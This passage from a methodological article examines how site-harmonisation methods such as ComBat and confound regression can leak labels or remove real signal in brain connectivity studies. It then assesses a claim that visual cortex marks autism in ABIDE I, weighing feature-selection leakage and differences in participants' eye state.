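| Patients, before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Controls, before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Patients, after | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Controls, after | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.018 |

Patients and controls still differ by 0.10 within each site, but in the pooled data the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.036. Most of what the analyst removed as a site effect was the effect of the disorder.

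The share of a group difference that remains after subtracting site averages depends only on the number of patients and controls at each site. It equals the sum over sites of (patients × controls)/(patients + controls), divided by the same ratio for the whole sample. Here that gives (9 + 9)/50 = 0.36. For ABIDE I, the counts that Wen and colleagues list give 0.99, so subtracting site averages would remove only about 1% of a group difference. For the 65 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in the Japanese data, all from one hospital, the share is 0.50 when they are compared with every control.

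The common solution is to include the diagnosis in X, so that ComBat estimates the group difference within sites and preserves it. But this makes the result depend heavily on the few people whose diagnosis is in the minority at their site. Suppose the scanners are again identical and the connection has a true average of 0.35 in everyone. By chance, the 10 controls at site A average 0.32 and the 10 patients at site B average 0.38, while the two large groups average exactly 0.35.

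In the pooled data, patients and controls have almost the same average, 0.353 and 0.347. Within each site, however, patients average 0.03 higher. A model that includes diagnosis fits these data best with a group difference of 0.03 and a scanner at site A that reads 0.03 too low. After the correction, patients average 0.365 and controls 0.335 at both sites. The correction has turned chance results from 20 people into an apparent difference between patients and controls across all 200.

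A standard significance test on the adjusted data then exaggerates the evidence. If the connection's standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error of the group difference is about 0.024, because the difference is estimated from comparisons within sites. A test that ignores site uses 0.014, so the 0.03 difference looks significant. By the same calculation, about 24% of connections unrelated to the diagnosis would pass a 5% threshold, which in a table of 6,670 connections means about 1,600 false findings instead of 330.

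Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, derived this effect and showed that it depends on the imbalance, so larger samples with the same imbalance don't reduce it. They also found it in a published study of gene activity that had used ComBat, with the treatment protected, to compare a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. When they repeated this analysis on the study's public data, 2,011 genes differed between the drugs, but only 11 did when they included batch in the statistical test itself. Protected ComBat also produced too many small p-values when they tested it on random numbers.

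An ordinary held-out test may miss the problem, because new people from site A, most of them patients, would receive the same upward correction as the training group. In the example, the correction alone would put held-out patients 0.024 above held-out controls. Comparing patients with controls within each site would show no difference.

### Protecting the diagnosis in a predictive model

Prediction adds another difficulty, because nobody knows a new person's diagnosis before the model predicts it. The adjusted value in the ComBat formula can be rewritten as

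(connectivity − γ)/δ + (1 − 1/δ)(α + Xβ).

If the site's scale δ is 1, the diagnosis in X cancels out of the formula. Otherwise, the adjusted scan depends directly on the diagnosis. With δ = 1.25 and a fitted group difference of 0.03, the formula adds 0.006 to a patient's value compared with a control with the same measurement. The change is tiny, but it follows a fixed pattern across thousands of connections, and a network can learn to detect that pattern.

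In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured the consequences on structural scans. They selected people so that the target was either tied to site or equally common at every site. In the dementia data where the target was tied to site, for example, one site had 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls, and the other had the reverse. The table gives the area under the curve.

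| Adjustment | Sex, tied | Sex, balanced | Dementia, tied | Dementia, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat, target not protected | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat, target protected using test labels | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| *PrettYharmonize* | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The results for sex show most clearly that ComBat can delete real signal. The balanced data confirm that these scans contain a lot of information about sex, yet unprotected ComBat reduced the tied result to 0.70. The dementia result is harder to interpret, because part of the 0.81 probably came from recognising the site, and losing that part would be an improvement. In the balanced data, no adjustment noticeably changed prediction.

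Nieto and colleagues' method, *PrettYharmonize*, avoids using the test labels. It adjusts each test scan once for every possible diagnosis, makes a prediction from each version, and trains a second model to combine the predictions. On simulated data in which only site effects predicted the label, it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%. Complete removal of the site effects would give 50%.

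The method may still use site on real data. When predicting whether intensive-care patients with sepsis would survive, it scored 0.86 when site and outcome were linked and 0.71 when they were balanced. In the linked version, the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the link itself could have raised the score.

Protecting the diagnosis remains common. In *TSCNet*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted connectivity with ComBat while protecting diagnosis, age and sex, and reported 81.2% accuracy on ABIDE and 82.4% on ADHD-200. If they adjusted the test scans this way too, the network's input depended partly on the diagnoses it had to predict. Their ABIDE accuracy is nine points above Dong and colleagues' best result. Such leakage may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used different participants and networks.

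### Fitting the adjustment on everyone

Estimating the site shifts from all the scans before dividing them into training and test sets can cause leakage, even if the analyst doesn't use the diagnosis. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, tested this on simulated measurements of cortical thickness. They trained a classifier to identify the site from data harmonized with ComBat, and compared its accuracy with and without the leak. These are the results for 25 people per site.

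| Sites | Guessing | ComBat fitted on training people only | ComBat fitted on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| 36 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

With the leak, the classifier did worse than guessing, probably because the adjustment sets each site's overall average to the same value. If a site's training people are slightly above that value, its test people must be slightly below it, so the rule the classifier learns tends to misclassify them. A site probe that scores clearly below chance is therefore a warning of leakage, though it is easy to mistake for very successful harmonisation. The effect was smaller with 250 people per site but did not disappear.

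The solution is to re-estimate every shift and scale within each training set, and Marzi and colleagues provide free software that does this. This isn't enough for leave-one-site-out testing, because ComBat has no shift for a site it has never seen, so researchers have to estimate one from that site's scans. If those scans come mostly from patients, the shift will include part of the disorder's effect, as in the example with sites A and B.

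### When regression adds the confound

Confound regression can go wrong even when the analyst fits it only on the training set. Hamdan and colleagues found that subtracting a confound can make the confound easier for a non-linear model to detect, an effect they call confound leakage.

In the simplest case, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.40 in people without depression and 0.42 in people with it. Subtracting each group's average leaves values of −0.40 and 0.60 in the first group and −0.42 and 0.58 in the second. A decision tree can then identify everyone with depression from a feature that barely differed between the groups before. Correlations vary continuously, so this exact case is unlikely in connectivity data. But Hamdan and colleagues found a similar effect in continuous features with skewed or two-peaked distributions, and it grew with the number of features.

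Their clinical example used speech recordings from 126 people, half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 6,016 features per person. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an area under the curve of 0.71. This rose to 0.86 after the researchers removed age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they removed only the depression score.

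To find out why, they shuffled each feature across people, which destroyed its relation to ADHD, and then removed the depression score as before. The area under the curve should have been 0.5 but was 0.84. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the depression score, which correlated with ADHD at 0.61. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* also gives this kind of leakage as a possible explanation for why its predictions were slightly better after confound removal than before.

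Linear models did not show the effect in any of Hamdan and colleagues' tests, but neural networks did. The shuffling test can miss some cases, so passing it makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out. When accuracy rises after regression, the test is worth running before concluding that the regression uncovered signs of the disorder.

### What goes with the site signal

Two recent studies measured what else disappears when site information is removed from a network's features. Both used mainly structural scans, so their figures may not apply to functional connectivity.

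Rahbar used a network pretrained on brain scans. A probe on the network's last layer could identify the site with a score of 0.94, which fell to 0.066 after INLP and to 0 after ComBat. When Rahbar then predicted participants' sex at sites left out of training, balanced accuracy was 58.0% without removal, 62.6% after INLP and 61.6% after ComBat. Neither method significantly improved predictions of sex or autism. ComBat did better than INLP for autism, but it was set to preserve differences related to diagnosis, so the comparison may favour it unfairly.

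The damage was much clearer in segmentation, where a network labels which brain structure each voxel belongs to. Rahbar measured the overlap with reference labels, which is 1 for a perfect match. Removing the site directions at the last stage did not change the overlap, but removing them at all five stages reduced it from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. Removing the site directions at all five stages reduced the overlap for cerebral white matter only from 0.89 to 0.79, but reduced it from 0.88 to 0.04 for the thalamus and from 0.83 to less than 0.01 for the hippocampus.

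Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy. That is probably right, but the drop in performance may overstate how much anatomy was lost. After removing the directions, Rahbar did not retrain the part of the network that draws the labels, so that part had to work with unfamiliar input.

Luu and Tuchinov retrained the classifiers after each removal of the acquisition signal when they tested recognition of the type of MRI image in an unseen dataset. They applied INLP, LEACE, adversarial training and CORAL (which adjusts each dataset's features to a common average and covariance) to each of their eight representations. None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved the prediction, and seven made it significantly worse. The best representation, *3DINO*, scored 72% before removal, 72% after INLP and 51% after adversarial training.

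LEACE removed far more dataset information than adversarial training did. For the seven representations taken from networks, a probe's accuracy at identifying the source dataset fell from at least 84% to between 3% and 26% after LEACE, but only to between 72% and 90% after adversarial training. The opposing network's failure to identify the site during training is therefore weak evidence that the site signal is gone, because a new probe trained afterwards may still detect it.

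Luu and Tuchinov attribute the lack of improvement to the same mismatch between datasets that made the original classifiers fail. Two types of image might differ mainly in feature 1 in one dataset, and mainly in feature 2 in another. The directions that distinguish the datasets also contain these differences between image types, so removing those directions destroys information about image type. LEACE reduced the accuracy of predicting image type within the training datasets by 14 to 24 points, while removing random directions reduced it by 1 to 5 points.

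Two further results support this explanation. Subtracting each dataset's average did not significantly improve the prediction, so a simple shift between datasets was not the main problem. Predictions were also better for datasets where the differences between image types pointed in directions similar to those in the training data (rank correlation of 0.60).

Sex was a partial exception. With simple image statistics as features, subtracting each dataset's average raised accuracy in predicting sex from 51% to 61%, and CORAL raised it to 65%. Aligning datasets can therefore help when they differ by a shift, and subtracting the averages is an easy way to test whether it does.

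### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends more on how the dataset was designed than on how sophisticated the method is. The "surviving share" in the table is the quantity that was 0.36 for sites A and B and 0.99 for ABIDE I.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Enough people remain after balancing | Balance or match the training set |
| Surviving share close to 1 | ComBat without the diagnosis, fitted on training people only |
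| Surviving share well below 1, with both groups at every site | Compare patients and controls within sites, or include site in the statistical model |
| Some sites with only patients or only controls | Leave those sites out of the comparison |
| All patients at one site and all controls at another | Collect new data |
| The same people scanned at several sites | Subtract the scanner differences measured in those people |
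| A continuous confound, such as movement | Regression followed by a linear classifier |
| A deep network trained on images | Adversarial training or erasure, judged on unseen sites |

*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls including site in the statistical model a one-step method, and Nygaard and colleagues give this as their main advice for unbalanced data. It suits a claim that a connection differs between patients and controls, because the result then reflects the uncertainty about the site effect.

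A travelling-subject study gives the most direct estimate of the scanner's effect, but Nieto and colleagues point out that it is expensive and that its measurements go out of date when equipment changes.

It is also reasonable to leave the data unadjusted when site and diagnosis are nearly independent. A model trained on unadjusted data should be the baseline for every other method in the table.

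### Checks after removal

The first check is to repeat all the probes, including the non-linear ones, on the adjusted features, and to test them on people whose data were not used in the adjustment. If the scores for age, sex and diagnosis fall along with the score for site, the adjustment removed more than the site signal, although some fall is inevitable where the sites recruited people of different ages. For linear erasure, removing the same number of random directions shows how much loss to expect from deletion alone.

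Another check is to repeat the whole analysis with random numbers in place of the connectivity data, while keeping the real sites and diagnoses. If accuracy within each site is then not at chance, the adjustment is creating a difference between the groups. Shuffling the original features before confound regression is a similar test for confound leakage.

The adjusted and unadjusted models should then go through the same tests on unseen sites and on the other eye state. If removal raises accuracy only at the training sites, it has not made the model more general. The attribution map should also be recalculated. If visual cortex disappears from the map after an adjustment for eye state, the model may have depended on eye state, or the adjustment may have removed a real difference in the same connections. A real difference should still be visible in the unadjusted data when everyone compared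 had the same eye state.

Even if the site probe does no better than chance, the highlighted region may not be a biomarker. If autistic participants move more than controls at all 17 sites, a perfect adjustment for site leaves that difference in the data, and the network can still use it to predict the diagnosis.

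## Worked example: is visual cortex a marker of autism?

The claim by Vidya and colleagues that visual cortex is a marker of autism combines two findings. Their network is 98.2% accurate, and an attribution map ranks primary visual cortex highest. These findings need separate explanations, because something that inflated the accuracy might not be the reason visual cortex ranked first.

### How the study worked

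Vidya and colleagues began with the 1,112 people in ABIDE I and excluded those whose heads moved more than 0.2 mm on average between images. This left 408 autistic people and 476 controls, aged 7 to 64, from 17 sites. They then cut each person's 6,670 correlations to 1,000 with recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the diagnosis and discards the correlations with the smallest weights.

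The network was an autoencoder with a classifier on top. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This one compressed 1,000 correlations into 500 numbers and then 100. The researchers first trained it without the diagnoses, using a penalty that kept most of its units inactive, and then trained it together with the classifier to predict the diagnosis. Each round of five-fold cross-validation used 64% of people for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

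An accuracy of 98.2% means about 16 mistakes among 884 people. Without the exclusion for movement, accuracy was 91%. The 98.2% came from scans cleaned with DPARSF, one of four preprocessing pipelines available for ABIDE I. The other three gave 97.6% (CPAC), 97.2% (CCS) and 93.1% (NIAK).

To decide which attribution method to trust, the researchers compared seven of them with ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features and retrains the network. They set between 1% and 99% of the connections to zero. Accuracy fell fastest when Integrated Gradients chose the connections, and three related gradient methods did nearly as well. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs, did little better than random removal.

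The researchers then counted how often each brain region appeared among the connections that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. These are the top five regions for each pipeline they analysed.

| Rank | CCS | CPAC | DPARSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left calcarine | Right calcarine | Left calcarine |
| 2 | Right superior occipital | Right cuneus | Right gyrus rectus |
| 3 | Right middle occipital | Right superior occipital | Right cuneus |
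| 4 | Right cuneus | Right inferior frontal | Left middle temporal |
| 5 | Right angular | Left angular | Right cerebellum |

The calcarine sulcus is the fold that contains most of primary visual cortex, and the cuneus and occipital gyri lie around it. Each full list has 12 regions, four or five of them in the occipital lobe. Only 12 of the atlas's 116 regions are occipital, so a random list of 12 would include about one. Only four regions appear in all three lists, and all four are visual. The network evidently relied on visual connections more than on most others, but the reason is unclear.

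### Was the selection inside the folds?

The result suffers from leakage if the researchers chose the 1,000 connections once, using all 884 people, instead of choosing them separately within each training set. Both the paper and an earlier version, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), describe the selection before the cross-validation but don't specify which the researchers did. A methods section doesn't always follow the order of the computation, so this doesn't prove there was a leak, but it is a reason to check the code that Vidya and colleagues link to.

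The results give good reason to check. According to the paper, deep networks given all the correlations directly had peaked at 66.8% on this task. Vidya and colleagues plausibly attribute this to having too many features for too few people, but leaky feature selection would produce the same kind of jump in accuracy. A 2019 network that also combined recursive feature elimination with a sparse autoencoder reached 93.5%, while Dong and colleagues compared five designs on ABIDE I and found none above 72.2%.

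We can repeat the earlier calculation with random numbers for a study of this size. Suppose we pick the 1,000 of 6,670 random features that best separate 408 patients from 476 controls, and only then divide people into folds. The same simple classifier would be right about 93% of the time in cross-validation, or about 90% with all 1,112 people.

Real correlations would make the inflation smaller, but recursive elimination selects features that work well together, which could make it larger. So we can't tell from this calculation how much of the 98.2% is real, but it shows that a leak could produce accuracy in this range without any signal from autism.

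It also suggests another explanation for the rise from 91% to 98.2%. If the selection leaked, accuracy would rise somewhat just because the sample got smaller. Vidya and colleagues may still be right in concluding that autoencoders have difficulty reconstructing scans with a lot of movement. Excluding 228 people at random and rerunning the analysis would separate the two effects. The actual exclusion removed 24% of the autistic participants and 17% of the controls, so the people who remained may differ in age or severity from those who were removed.

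As evidence against overfitting, the paper shows that validation error fell steadily during training, along with training error. This would be reassuring if the 1,000 connections had been chosen without using data from people in the validation set. Otherwise, validation error would fall even if the model were overfitting, because the connections would already fit those people's diagnoses.

Another reason for doubt is the quality of the diagnoses. ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I* page describes how each centre made them. In Munich, staff gave a standard observational assessment to autistic children but not to adults. In Hartford, researchers used assessments to confirm diagnoses that various outside clinicians had made. At least 2% of people in such a collection very probably have a doubtful label, and a model that detects autism itself should disagree with some of those labels.

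A leak would affect the map as well as the accuracy. After the selection, each region keeps on average about 17 of its original 115 connections, but some regions will keep many more than others. The region score counts appearances among the top connections, so a region that kept 40 has more chances to score than one that kept five. The ranking could therefore partly reflect the linear classifier that made the selection rather than the deep network. Dividing each region's count by its number of surviving connections would show whether visual cortex still comes first.

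ROAR can't detect this problem either, since accuracy also falls when the analyst removes a connection that separates these 884 people only by chance. The benchmark does support using Integrated Gradients to describe this network.

### Agreement between pipelines

Vidya and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking the network found a genuine marker rather than an artefact of the dataset. One is that visual regions stood out in all three pipelines.

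The CCS, CPAC and DPARSF pipelines clean the same recordings in different ways. A participant whose eyes were closed during the scan therefore has closed eyes in all three versions, and sleepiness, medication and the scanner are also the same in each. A difference that arose by chance, because of which 884 people were in the sample, would tend to appear in all three as well. Agreement between the pipelines does rule out a quirk of one piece of software, but that was not the most likely artefact.

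The agreement between pipelines is also less complete than the paper suggests. The researchers left NIAK, the pipeline that differed most from the rest, out of the region analysis because of its lower accuracy. They report that the other three agree on the angular gyrus, which is involved in language, but CCS ranks the right one and the other two rank the left.

Maximo, Keown and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to local connectivity in autism using resting state functional connectivity MRI*, found a similar kind of stability. They compared 29 autistic children and adolescents with 29 matched controls, using 12 analysis pipelines. The autistic group generally had stronger local connectivity in occipital and posterior temporal regions across the pipelines. Finding a difference in visual cortex in a second sample is stronger evidence than finding it with a second pipeline, but all 12 analyses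 compare the same 58 people.

### Agreement with other research

The other reason is that independent research also links visual cortex to autism. Vidya and colleagues cite a 2022 study of brain tissue, which found that gene activity in autism was altered across the cortex and most abnormal in primary visual cortex. They also cite work on how autistic people perceive motion, on unusual fast rhythms in visual cortex, and on twins, where the autistic twin had weaker connectivity between the brainstem and the cuneus.

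This research makes it more plausible that visual cortex differs in autism, but it can't show that the network detected such a difference. The study's atlas has no brainstem region, for example, so the network had no data on the connection that the twin research examined. Gene activity doesn't predict whether two regions should be more or less correlated. The paper's region scores also don't show whether the autistic participants had stronger or weaker visual connections. Vidya and colleagues leave that to future work, so nobody can yet check whether the direction agrees with earlier findings.

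Autism research has also implicated so much of the brain that almost any map would match some earlier findings. The paper's introduction lists the frontal and temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum, primary sensory cortex and two large networks. Vidya and colleagues found frontal regions less prominent than visual ones, and explained that a resting scan makes few demands on planning. This explanation is reasonable, but with it the results would have seemed to fit the literature whether frontal cortex ranked high or low.

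Other connectivity studies would be a better comparison, but their results are much less consistent. King and colleagues found different results in ABIDE I and ABIDE II, and no difference survived correction in their separate group from Utah. Only one site had significant differences when analysed alone, and these were mostly in default mode and frontoparietal connections. The strongest independent support comes from Holiga and colleagues, who replicated areas of raised connectivity, including one that extended into primary visual cortex.

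### What ABIDE recorded about participants' eyes

Vidya and colleagues discuss noise from different scanners and protocols, but they do not analyse eye state. The instructions about eye state are easy to find because ABIDE publishes a description of each site's scan. This table combines those descriptions with the number of people from each site in the study.

| Instruction | Sites | Autistic | Controls |
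|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed | Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh, Social Brain Lab, Stanford, Trinity | 96 | 97 |
| Eyes open | Hartford, Kennedy Krieger, Michigan, Oregon, San Diego, UCLA, Utah, Yale | 194 | 223 |
| Different for different people | Munich, New York University (NYU) | 91 | 122 |
| Fixation in one sample, not stated in the other | Leuven | 27 | 34 |

At the 14 sites that gave every participant the same instruction about their eyes, 33% of the autistic participants and 30% of the controls were told to close them. Predicting autism from the instruction alone would therefore give a balanced accuracy of only about 51%. So the simplest version of the eye-state explanation, that autistic people and controls mostly came from sites with different instructions, does not work for this dataset.

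The other three sites could widen the gap. At NYU, the largest site, most participants looked at a cross, but some were told to keep their eyes closed, and a few closed them against instructions. In Munich, some participants closed their eyes while others looked at a picture of a starry sky. If, at these two sites and in the unclear Leuven sample, every autistic participant had closed eyes and every control had open eyes, eye instruction alone would allow a balanced accuracy of about 65%. A model that also used the site could classify about 68% of people correctly, compared with 56.4% using site alone.

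That is a worst case, and the true figure is probably much lower. Even the worst case is 30 points below 98.2%, so differences in instruction can't account for the accuracy. They could still affect the ranking of regions. A map shows which connections the model uses most, and it can rank visual cortex first even if that region contributes only a few points of accuracy.

Finding the exact figure requires counting individual participants. The Preprocessed Connectomes Project, which distributes the cleaned scans, also offers a spreadsheet with all the participant information from the original release, including eye status. Cross-tabulating eye status with diagnosis, first overall and then within NYU and Munich, would take a few minutes.

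*ICA-based Resting-State Networks Obtained on Large Autism fMRI Dataset ABIDE* (2024) judged this kind of check unnecessary because it considered the effects of different eye instructions negligible in such a large sample. The near balance at the 14 sites gives that view some support, but the sample size does not. Scanning more people reduces random error without correcting an imbalance between the groups, and a network trained on more examples of open and closed eyes gets better at telling them apart.

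The column is also limited because most sites describe only an instruction to participants, although NYU used an eye tracker. Carnegie Mellon switched off the room lights and acknowledges that participants may have fallen asleep, whereas Yale checked afterwards that nobody had. If autistic participants dozed off more or less often than controls at sites like Carnegie Mellon, the column would not show it. Software that estimates eye state from the eyeballs could help, but it needs the original scans because the preprocessing pipelines remove everything outside the brain.

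The site descriptions show at least one other difference linked to diagnosis. In Munich, most autistic children had a scan of 200 images instead of the standard 120, so that researchers could discard images spoiled by movement. If all 200 were kept, the random error in those children's correlations would be about 23% smaller, and a network could learn to recognise the difference. Munich contributed only 42 of the 884 people, so the effect on overall accuracy must be small, but the protocol table should include a column for scan length.

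### Does the visual difference depend on eye state?

The most relevant evidence comes from Nair and colleagues (2018), whose study *Atypical local brain connectivity in pediatric autism spectrum disorder* cites as showing that whether participants' eyes are open or closed can affect this kind of result. Nair and colleagues compared 147 autistic and 184 typically developing participants aged 7 to 18, from several ABIDE sites and their own laboratory. They kept only scans with little movement and matched the groups closely. They measured regional homogeneity, which is how closely the signal in a voxel follows those of its immediate neighbours.

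In every sample scanned with eyes open, the autistic group had higher regional homogeneity in visual regions at the back of the brain. Among participants scanned with eyes closed, the autistic group had lower homogeneity in some visual regions and higher homogeneity in the posterior cingulate cortex, which is further forward. The exact locations varied a lot, and very few voxels differed between groups in more than one sample.

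Everyone in an eyes-open sample had the same instruction, so unequal instructions can't explain the higher values in visual cortex, and those values could reflect a real difference. But the direction of the difference changes when people close their eyes, so it is not a fixed property of autistic visual cortex.

The comparison has weaknesses too. The eyes-open and eyes-closed samples came from different people at different sites, so something other than eye state could have caused the change. Autistic participants may also have looked around more, or closed their eyes more often, despite the instruction. Regional homogeneity describes neighbouring voxels, whereas the network received correlations between whole regions, so a local difference within the calcarine sulcus could leave its correlation with other regions unchanged.

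If the direction does reverse, pooling the sites cancels most of the difference. Suppose a visual connection is 0.3 standard deviations stronger in autistic people with open eyes and 0.3 weaker in those with closed eyes. At the 14 sites with a single instruction, 68% of people had their eyes open, so the average difference would be only about 0.11. A deep network could do better by detecting eye state and interpreting the connection's strength accordingly. Visual cortex might then rank first both because it shows whether the eyes are open and because it differs between the groups.

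Later work has not settled the question. *Atypical local brain connectivity in pediatric autism spectrum disorder* pooled 11 experiments on regional homogeneity in autistic children and adolescents. Ten had reported an increase, several of them in the calcarine cortex, but no increase was significant in the combined analysis. The meta-analysis suggests that either the locations of the increases or the participants' eye state varied too much between samples. It had too few experiments to test the effect of eye state, which some had not reported.

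*Cortical Network Overconnectivity Relates to Sensory, Cognitive, and Social Dimensions* takes a more favourable view, noting that several independent groups of autistic people have shown increased local connectivity in the occipital lobe with their eyes open. Its own data are EEG recordings of young children watching silent videos. The videos kept the children cooperative, but the paper acknowledges that attention and gaze could have influenced the results.

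Another EEG study, *Resting state EEG power spectrum and functional connectivity in autism*, tested for average differences between autistic people and controls with eyes open and with eyes closed. Of its ten measures, which included the strength of the alpha rhythm and two kinds of connectivity, only the change in the recording when participants opened their eyes differed significantly (p = 0.042). The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. With ten independent tests, at least one would be significant by chance about 40% of the time. If the difference is real, it fits the idea that autistic and non-autistic brains respond slightly differently to opening the eyes. The results do not support a large visual difference in both states.

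### Four explanations and what would distinguish them

Visual cortex could have ranked first for at least four reasons. It may be connected differently in autistic people whether their eyes are open or closed. Autistic participants and controls may have had their eyes open for different amounts of time. A real difference between the groups may appear only with eyes open, or only with eyes closed. Or the selection may have kept connections that distinguished autistic participants from controls among these 884 people by chance.

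The explanations predict different results in three tests: splitting participants by the eye-status column, holding out whole sites, and scanning new participants once with eyes open and once with eyes closed.

| Explanation | Dividing by eye status | Held-out sites | Two scans per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting visual difference | Same difference with eyes open and closed | Visual connections still predict the diagnosis | Difference in both scans |
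| Unequal eye state | Difference disappears | Visual connections fail where everyone's eyes were in the same state | No difference in either scan |
| Difference in one state only | Difference in one group, or opposite directions | Works between sites with the same instruction, fails between the two kinds | Difference in one scan, or opposite directions |
| Chance and a leaky selection | Difference may appear in both groups | Accuracy falls sharply and other regions come first | No difference in either scan |

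The fourth row shows why the eye-status column isn't enough. If the analyst selects connections because they separated the 884 people, then divides those same people by eye state, a chance difference could easily appear in both groups and seem to hold regardless of eye state. The other results don't mean much until the selection is repeated without the test people.

More than one explanation may be right. On present evidence, a leak is the simplest explanation for the accuracy, since neither site nor eye instruction comes close to producing it and other well-tested models of ABIDE I score far lower. The leak remains unproven until someone checks the code. For the prominence of visual cortex, a difference that depends on eye state has the most direct support, from Nair and colleagues. Unequal instructions seem a weak explanation because the sites are so nearly balanced, but unequal behaviour,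 such as dozing, could still contribute.

### Tests that need no new scans

Anyone with the public data could do most of this work in a few days. Vidya and colleagues report that training, cross-validation and the ROAR analysis took about two hours on a desktop computer, so repeating the analysis many times is practical.

The first step is to run the selection separately within each training set and see what accuracy remains. A second check is to shuffle the diagnoses before the selection and run the original code unchanged. If accuracy still reaches 90%, that confirms the leak. If it drops to about 50%, the selection was sound and something else explains the 98.2%.

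The next step is to hold out whole sites, because five-fold cross-validation put people from nearly every site in both the training and test sets. In slides for *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on ABIDE and don't know how the model performs on other data. They add that without people who have other conditions, such as ADHD, they might have built a detector of neurodiversity in general. The published paper also calls the findings preliminary, but its summary says that the agreement with other research confirms genuine markers of autism, which is a much stronger claim than tests on ABIDE alone can support.

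For eye state, the sites divide naturally into eight with eyes open (417 people) and six with eyes closed (193 people). The analyst trains a model on one set and tests it on the other, then compares its accuracy with that of a model trained and tested on sites that share an instruction. A test on 193 people has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a five-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Leaving out NYU and Munich loses 213 people, but it removes the sites where the instruction could differ between the autism and control groups.

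An analyst could also calculate the direction and size of the difference between autistic people and controls for every visual connection, then compare the pattern with the one Costumero and colleagues found between closed and open eyes in healthy people. If the two patterns are very similar, one group probably had their eyes closed more or was sleepier. If the autistic group differs mainly in connections that eye state hardly affects, that explanation is much less likely.

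ABIDE II can then serve as an outside test, once the analyst removes anyone who also took part in ABIDE I. Choosing the visual connections and their direction in advance gives the test one clear outcome and keeps the analyst from picking another region afterwards.

### A study with two scans per person

Existing data can't fully separate eye state from site, because almost everyone in ABIDE I was scanned under only one instruction, eyes open or eyes closed, and each site had its own scanner. Guerreiro and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning each person in both states. An equivalent autism study would scan autistic people and controls in both states on the same scanner. Half of each group would start with eyes open, to balance out growing sleepiness, and a camera would record whether participants followed the instructions.

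The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a visual connection is 0.2 standard deviations stronger in autistic people when their eyes are open, about the size of the differences that Holiga and colleagues found in ABIDE. Detecting this with 80% probability takes about 390 people per group. If the connection is 0.2 standard deviations weaker in autistic people when their eyes are closed, about 100 per group would be enough to show that eye state matters, assuming that a person's two scans correlate at 0.5. If the difference between groups only disappears when the eyes are closed, showing that eye state matters would again take about 390 per group.

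Such a study is expensive, but smaller ones could rule out large effects. A study with 25 people per group could detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is what a single connection would need to classify about two-thirds of people correctly. If visual cortex is as strong a marker as an accuracy of 98.2% implies, a study of that size should find it in at least one of the two states.
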